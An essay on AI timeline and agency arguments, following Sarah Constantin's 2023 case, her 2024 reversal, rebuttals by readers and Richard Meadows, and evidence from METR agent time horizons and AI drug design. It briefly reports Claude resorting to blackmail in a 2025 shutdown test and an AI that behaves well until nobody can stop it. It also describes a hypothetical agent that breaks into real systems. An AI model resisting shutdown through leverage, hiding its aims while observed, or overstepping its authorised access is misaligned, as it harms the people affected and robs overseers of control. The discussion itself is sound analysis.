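In a stronger reply, one reader agreed with Constantin that robots that learn by acting on the world would attract little investment, but asked why programs couldn't get the practice from video games. In a game, a program can act, see the result and try something else millions of times, so the data are easy to generate. AI developers had already trained programs this way on multiplayer games. Another good example was DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues had presented in January 2023. It learned a world model of Minecraft by playing the game and used the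 model to find diamonds, which takes a long series of steps.

DreamerV3 makes it hard to argue that machine learning had no way to acquire causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge of Minecraft is much use elsewhere. A commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* calls virtual training environments "a huge market right now" but says it isn't clear how closely they must resemble reality for an AI to reach a given level of ability. This leaves a weaker form of Constantin's premise, a doubt about how far lessons from simulations apply outside them.

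### Goals that survive an ontology change

In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air" because he believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Chemists later concluded that phlogiston didn't exist. People who had wanted Priestley's air for breathing still wanted it, but described it differently. A machine with the goal of minimizing the phlogiston in a tank would be left with a goal that no longer referred to anything.

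Constantin thought AI systems were like that machine. Her example was a chess engine trained on only one format for representing the game, which generally couldn't transfer its skill to another. A person who learns chess on a wooden board can also play on a screen or by calling out moves, with the same goal of checkmating the opponent. Constantin was applying her 2017 distinction between percepts and concepts to goals. An AI that kept improving would have to keep revising its categories, and she didn't see how its goals would stay the same as it did.

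A commenter replied that the chess problem was easy to solve by connecting the engine to a vision network that reads pictures of boards. The response was that this would produce two AIs with some code in between. The vision network would recognize the pieces, and the code would translate its output into the format the engine already used. The engine still could not play directly from the pictures.

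Another commenter was willing to count the combination as one mind. Specialized models might be like regions of a brain, none of which is intelligent alone. A single neuron has no goals in the world either, since it only fires when stimulated.

Who connects the models matters more than where to draw the system's boundary. In the chess case, a programmer connects them after noticing that the format has changed. Constantin's point was that an AI that depends on this has no way to cope with a change its programmers didn't foresee. Joining models together doesn't answer her point unless the system can do it by itself.

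The first commenter gave a better example, a network that can translate between two languages without having seen any direct translations between them. In 2016, Google engineers reported that a network trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could translate Portuguese into Spanish, though no one had written a converter for that pair. This is a transfer of skill and not of a goal, but it suggests that training can produce representations that don't depend on one format.

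Even if Constantin was right that goals tend to break, a broken goal isn't always harmless. The machine in the phlogiston example might stop working, or it might attach its goal to whatever looks most similar in the new chemistry and pursue that instead. The second outcome is close to what doomers fear, an AI competently pursuing something its makers never intended. Her argument works only if the first outcome is much more common, at least among systems capable enough to be dangerous.

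### Who would build it?

Constantin believed that the field gave researchers little incentive to work on agency. Machine-learning researchers were making rapid progress by improving deep networks a little at a time, and they got immediate professional credit for it. In 2024, she said she had thought it would be "career suicide" to depart from the prevailing approach. She also saw no business sense in robots trained with AI, because training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and the finished robot would cost too much to compete with a conventional one. Chatbots and image generators were easier ways to make money.

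A dangerous advance would therefore have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to work for years without recognition. Constantin found this encouraging because such people tend to publish their ideas. She thought it should be possible to find them, talk to them individually and persuade them not to push those ideas on the world, as long as the debate about AI didn't split into two hostile camps.

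The reader who had brought up video games expected investment in AI to grow enormously over the next decade. They thought that even if machine learning alone never produced a system that could notice its own concepts were mistaken, within 15 years the smartest people in the world would be excited about AGI and top researchers would be working on the missing pieces. They called this their main counterargument to many claims that the necessary theory doesn't exist yet, though they also found Constantin's closing proposal hopeful.

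Her proposal depends heavily on the number of dreamers. Suppose, for illustration, that each one is 90 percent likely to agree to hold back, independently of the others. With five dreamers, the chance that all agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With fifty, it is about half of one percent. If the reader was right about investment, so many capable people would be working on the theoretical gaps that the gaps would close and persuasion would fail.

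### Is distant AGI still dangerous?

The LessWrong commenter who said that someone with Constantin's views should still count as a doomer was "pretty sad" about the essay, and thought Constantin should have disputed how hard alignment is instead of how near AGI is.

The Deep Dish met the same objection in 2025. In the follow-up, its writer agreed that he could fairly be called a doomer at heart if his only disagreement were that language models don't lead to AGI. But he also shared Deutsch's view of AGI, and thought an AGI could explain to us whatever it knew. Constantin's other source of hope was that AGI might not come by default, because so few people would try to build it and they might listen to reason. Her disagreement with doomers is therefore about more than timing, but only as long as her view of the field's incentives holds.

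The link post summarized Constantin's timeline as "more than ten years," which would not have set her far apart from worried experts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He expected AGI in 5 to 20 years, a range that lies mostly beyond ten years. *The Problem* quotes him as giving a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, which someone who accepted the summary of Constantin's timeline could also believe.

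A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a delay affects the risk of disaster. Suppose that AGI has a 4 percent chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't yet arrived, and a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster when it does. The table gives the total risk if AGI could arrive immediately, if it can't arrive for ten years, and if people also use those ten years to halve the chance that it ends in disaster.

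| Years from now | No delay | Ten-year delay | Ten-year delay, danger halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 35% | 28% | 14% |
| 60 | 46% | 44% | 22% |

The delay removes all of the risk over the next decade but almost none of it over sixty years, where nearly all the benefit comes from what people do with the extra time. A long timeline is therefore a good reason not to panic, but it hardly justifies neglecting alignment, especially for someone who thinks the problem is hard and might need decades of work.

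The delay was also uncertain. The commenter who cited Gwern compared the situation to approaching a cliff in the dark, where it is sensible to test the ground rather than assume the edge is miles away. Constantin could answer that she wasn't entirely in the dark, because she had named abilities that people could watch for. Watching for them would show when her argument had failed, but it wouldn't guarantee ten years' notice.

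## Her 2024 change of mind and the evidence from AI agents

Constantin gave up much of her 2023 argument thirteen months later, in *Rethinking AI* (May 24, 2024). She now thought "the way to bet" was that the industry would sooner or later create real minds, as intelligent as people in every sense. She gave no date and wrote that emotionally she still wasn't worried.

Investment in robotics was a major reason Constantin changed her mind. In 2023 she had expected nobody to put serious resources into robots trained with AI. A year later, she noted that Figure AI had raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another robotics company, Skild, had reportedly raised almost $300 million. "I feel a little silly about this," she wrote. She had also assumed that serious researchers stayed away from AGI, but Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook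 on reinforcement learning, had gone into business to build it.

She traced these mistakes to a more general one. She had seen valuable technologies such as nuclear power and gene therapy stall for years, and had concluded that people often fail to do things that are possible and worth doing. But she had overlooked selection, which allows a technology to advance even when most groups are timid or set in their ways, as long as a few aren't and the money goes to whoever succeeds. For example, if each of 100 funded groups independently has a 2 percent chance of trying an unfashionable approach, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Constantin now thought only prohibition by force could permanently stop a sufficiently lucrative technology.

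A LessWrong reader had made a similar argument in 2023, predicting that investment would draw top researchers to the missing pieces of AGI. But funding only shows that people will try. Fusion research was funded for decades without producing a commercial power plant. Constantin's example of an ambitious approach paying off, Tesla's camera-only driving software, is also weak evidence. Waymo's cars, which use the laser sensors that Tesla left out, were already carrying passengers without a driver. Constantin had good reason to stop believing that nobody would try to build the missing abilities, but she gave much less evidence that they would succeed.

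### What she kept and what she left open

Constantin still thought that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. She was willing to bet that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would never replace laboratory experiments. Specifically, she didn't believe any drug would enter clinical trials unless someone had tested it in vitro, meaning outside a living body, before testing it in animals.

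She also still thought agency was special, though she didn't totally understand it, and that humans and other mammals clearly have it. She thought it might include awareness of one's own existence, and that an AI might need that before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources. She didn't think any model of the time had it.

That claim is much weaker than the one she made in 2023, because later models could gain an ability that the models of May 2024 lacked. It is also harder to test, because researchers can look for world models, causal reasoning and goals that survive an ontology change, but they have no agreed test for self-awareness.

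Constantin now expected AGI but had only questions about what it would do. One was how likely a nonhuman mind was to have goals incompatible with human life. Another was whether having a rigid goal of that kind would make an AI bad at operating in the real world. The second question draws on her point about ontology change, which she had used in 2023 as a reason not to expect a dangerous AGI soon and which now suggested that such an AGI might be limited in what it could do.

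She also asked what people select for when they choose which models to build and buy. If they keep the helpful ones and drop the harmful ones, AI might turn out friendly by default. But people can only select on behavior they see, so they would keep Alexander's cake-baking AI, which behaves well until nobody can stop it.

### Programming with Claude

Since then, Constantin has written about AI largely as a user. *I Vibecoded a Dispute Resolution App* (September 2025) describes how she built FairEnough, an app for settling arguments. Each person tells their side, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 gives a verdict, and the process repeats until everyone accepts a verdict. Claude also generated code for the app, which Constantin pasted in and tested bit by bit. She had never finished a web app before, but with Claude's help she had a minimal version in two weeks and a mostly satisfactory one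 in six.

She found Claude's syntax perfect and was impressed by how well it kept track of what each part of the code did, but it usually made mistakes in basic logic. It would write a function whose only purpose was to call another function, leave out the call, and fail to fix this after repeated reminders. When looking for a bug, it would propose increasingly elaborate theories while the mistake was on the next line.

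The bug hunting resembles the gadget repair in her 2023 essay, but without the moment of clarity. One hobby project is weak evidence, though, and Constantin gave a reason to expect better from other models. She had written that a language model's output is only as good as the human work it learned from, but she added in a footnote that this was no longer quite true of programming, because developers were training some models with reinforcement learning on objective measures, such as whether the code passes its tests. A model trained this way could in principle discover solutions that no human programmer had found. As she understood it, Claude Sonnet 4 had not been trained this way.

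In *Getting Back To It*, a post from early 2026, Constantin wrote that she was mostly no longer making high-level predictions about AI. But she expected AI to saturate artificial benchmarks eventually, after which further progress would need some kind of real-world ground truth. Compilers can provide it for code and actual outcomes for forecasts, while natural science might require a physical environment. This is her old claim about experiment, now part of an account of how AI could keep improving. The post lists 25 opinions, none of them about whether AI has agency. The closest she came to her questions about AI's goals was writing that Claude has better ethics than the average person.

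### The argument without its author

Other people kept using the 2023 argument. Richard Meadows quoted it at length in his Deep Dish essay *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer*, published on May 27, 2025.

Meadows supported her claim about agency with a theory from biology called active inference. On this theory, a living thing constantly predicts what it will sense. If a prediction is wrong, the living thing can revise it or act to make it come true. For example, a body that "expects" a certain blood pressure relaxes its blood vessels when the pressure gets too high. A language model has no blood pressure to regulate, and its parameters stay fixed while people use it, so Meadows thought it could only predict passively.

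He also conceded a lot that Constantin had not. He wrote that language models had needed to work out causality and world models to keep getting better at predicting text. Those were two of the three abilities she had thought AI research wasn't producing.

Some readers replied that reinforcement learning would produce agency too. One argued that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning selects for agency because it helps solve the problems people want AI to solve, and that evolution had selected for it in humans for a similar reason. In his July 2025 follow-up, Meadows answered that reinforcement learning works best when success is easy to score. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, could play itself endlessly, and the result of each game was always clear, but almost nothing in real life can be practiced and scored that way. He expected finely tuned tools for particular jobs,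 not a general agent.

He also quoted Ben Chugg, a machine-learning friend, on a mathematical result that people often cite in this debate. For any given function there is a neural network that approximates it closely, so some network could in theory do whatever a brain does. Chugg pointed out that this doesn't show what the networks people are actually building can do. Chugg is right, but the reader's argument was about what training rewards. That argument resembles Constantin's reason for changing her mind, which was that strong selection can find what works even if most people aren't looking for it. Meadows's point about scoring is the better answer, because it makes the dispute depend on how far AI can get beyond short, tidy tasks, which researchers can measure.

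### Finishing long tasks

Agency in Constantin's sense involves at least two abilities: to keep working at a long task despite obstacles, and to hold goals of one's own while one's picture of the world changes. An AI could have one of these abilities without the other.

The best-known measure of the first ability is the time horizon, from the research organization METR. METR tests AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and take many steps toward a task on their own. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the agent's results, roughly of the form

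P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the human working time, *h* is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time. If an agent has a time horizon of eight hours and β is 1 (an invented value), it will complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks, but it will reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

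The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and grew roughly sixfold over the next nine months. In March 2026, Windows on Theory (2026), a computer-science blog, still described exponential improvement, most visible in METR's graph. METR's long-run trend is a doubling every six or seven months, which would put the time horizon at around 20 hours by December 2026. That figure is an extrapolation, but it fits the fact that the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

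A time horizon of 20 hours means that the task would take a human 20 hours, not that an agent can work unsupervised for that long. The agent usually finishes much faster. By late 2025 the estimates for the best models could be wrong by more than a factor of two in either direction, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The tasks are mostly software and research problems that require no collaboration. When researchers applied the same method to operating a computer by looking at the screen, they found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at processing images.

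Meadows emphasized that agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and that models with hour-long time horizons still struggled to order a burrito. He granted that agents were also improving on the messy tasks.

Even with these limits, the best agents have much of the first ability. To finish a day's worth of programming, an agent has to notice what went wrong, change its plan and get back to the goal. If it kept overlooking mistakes on the next line, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for Constantin, it would rarely finish.

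### Holding goals of its own

There is less evidence about the second ability. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude in a scenario where engineers were about to shut it down, and Claude resorted to blackmail. Meadows was unimpressed, because the researchers had set up the scene and "Claude happily dies billions of times a day" when people close their conversations. He thought an agent needed at least a standing reward signal, a persistent state and some way to intervene in the world. AI agents can now intervene, and those that keep files can carry an objective from one session to the next, but somebody usually gave them that objective.

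An agent could have the first ability without the second. Suppose a company uses an agent to test its security by breaking into a copy of its network. The company tells the agent that everything it can reach is a simulation, but somebody has connected the agent to the internet by mistake. The agent finds signs that the systems it has reached are real, discounts them and breaks in.

Such an agent would be persistent but would not have the kind of agency Constantin thought was missing. Its goal came from the test, and it didn't revise its picture of the world when it should have. Someone who understood the purpose of the test would stop on realizing that the targets were real. The agent would keep following the instruction without regard to its purpose, much as the phlogiston machine might.

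Even that failure might not reflect a lack of ability. People also discount signs of danger when someone has told them it's only a drill, and training that rewards finishing tasks could teach a model to dismiss reasons to stop. A better test of the second ability would change the situation midway through a harmless task, so that the categories in the instructions no longer applied, and check whether the agent still did what the instructions were meant to achieve.

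Now that agents can finish long tasks, Constantin's distinction is less reassuring than it seemed in 2023. An agent like the one in this example could damage other people's systems while pursuing a goal that was not its own and misunderstanding where it was. That harm would still be very far from disempowering humanity, which she thought required real agency.

### Robots and drugs

Constantin was right to give up her doubts about investment in robots. But the investment doesn't show that the robots work well, or that they are cheaper than conventional ones, which was a large part of her original objection.

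A commenter on Constantin's post pointed to the X-62A Vista, a heavily modified F-16 fighter jet. AI flew it in mock dogfights against human pilots in ordinary F-16s, with a person on board the X-62A who could take over. The AI's control of the jet is impressive, but it is limited to one machine and one job. The mock dogfights were also real-world experiments, so they don't count against her claim that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

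Her bet about drugs looks safe. She would lose it only if AI made in vitro tests unnecessary, though that is a much lower bar than approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. In early 2026, Philipp Dubach wrote that a new drug-design system called IsoDDE had doubled AlphaFold 3's performance on hard benchmarks, but that no AI drug had FDA approval. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, is one of the most advanced AI drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both its biological target and the molecule. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some. Insilico had still tested the drug in cells and animals before the trial.

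But the bet is too easy to win. Cell tests are cheap compared with clinical trials, so a company would be foolish to skip them even if AI's designs nearly always worked. Measuring how many experiments AI can save would be more informative.

Meadows discussed a related question with Chugg and his co-host Vaden on their podcast, *Increments*. Vaden argued that the need for experiments would hold back even a very fast AGI. For example, nobody is sure why people sleep, and testing a theory about it requires recruiting participants and building equipment. Meadows came away more skeptical that this would hold an AGI back that much, since one that knew every book could think productively for a long time before it needed another experiment.

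How much faster thinking would speed up a project depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up 90 percent of the project's time and experiments the rest, infinitely fast thinking would make the project ten times faster. If experiments take up 90 percent, it would save only a tenth of the time.

AI could also speed up the experiments themselves. In early 2026, Constantin thought closed-loop "AI scientists", which automatically propose experiments, run them and analyze the data, were probably not yet operating at scale. She expected companies to announce them, at least as demonstrations, that year or the next. If these systems work, AI will still need experiments, as she argued, but it will no longer need people to run them.
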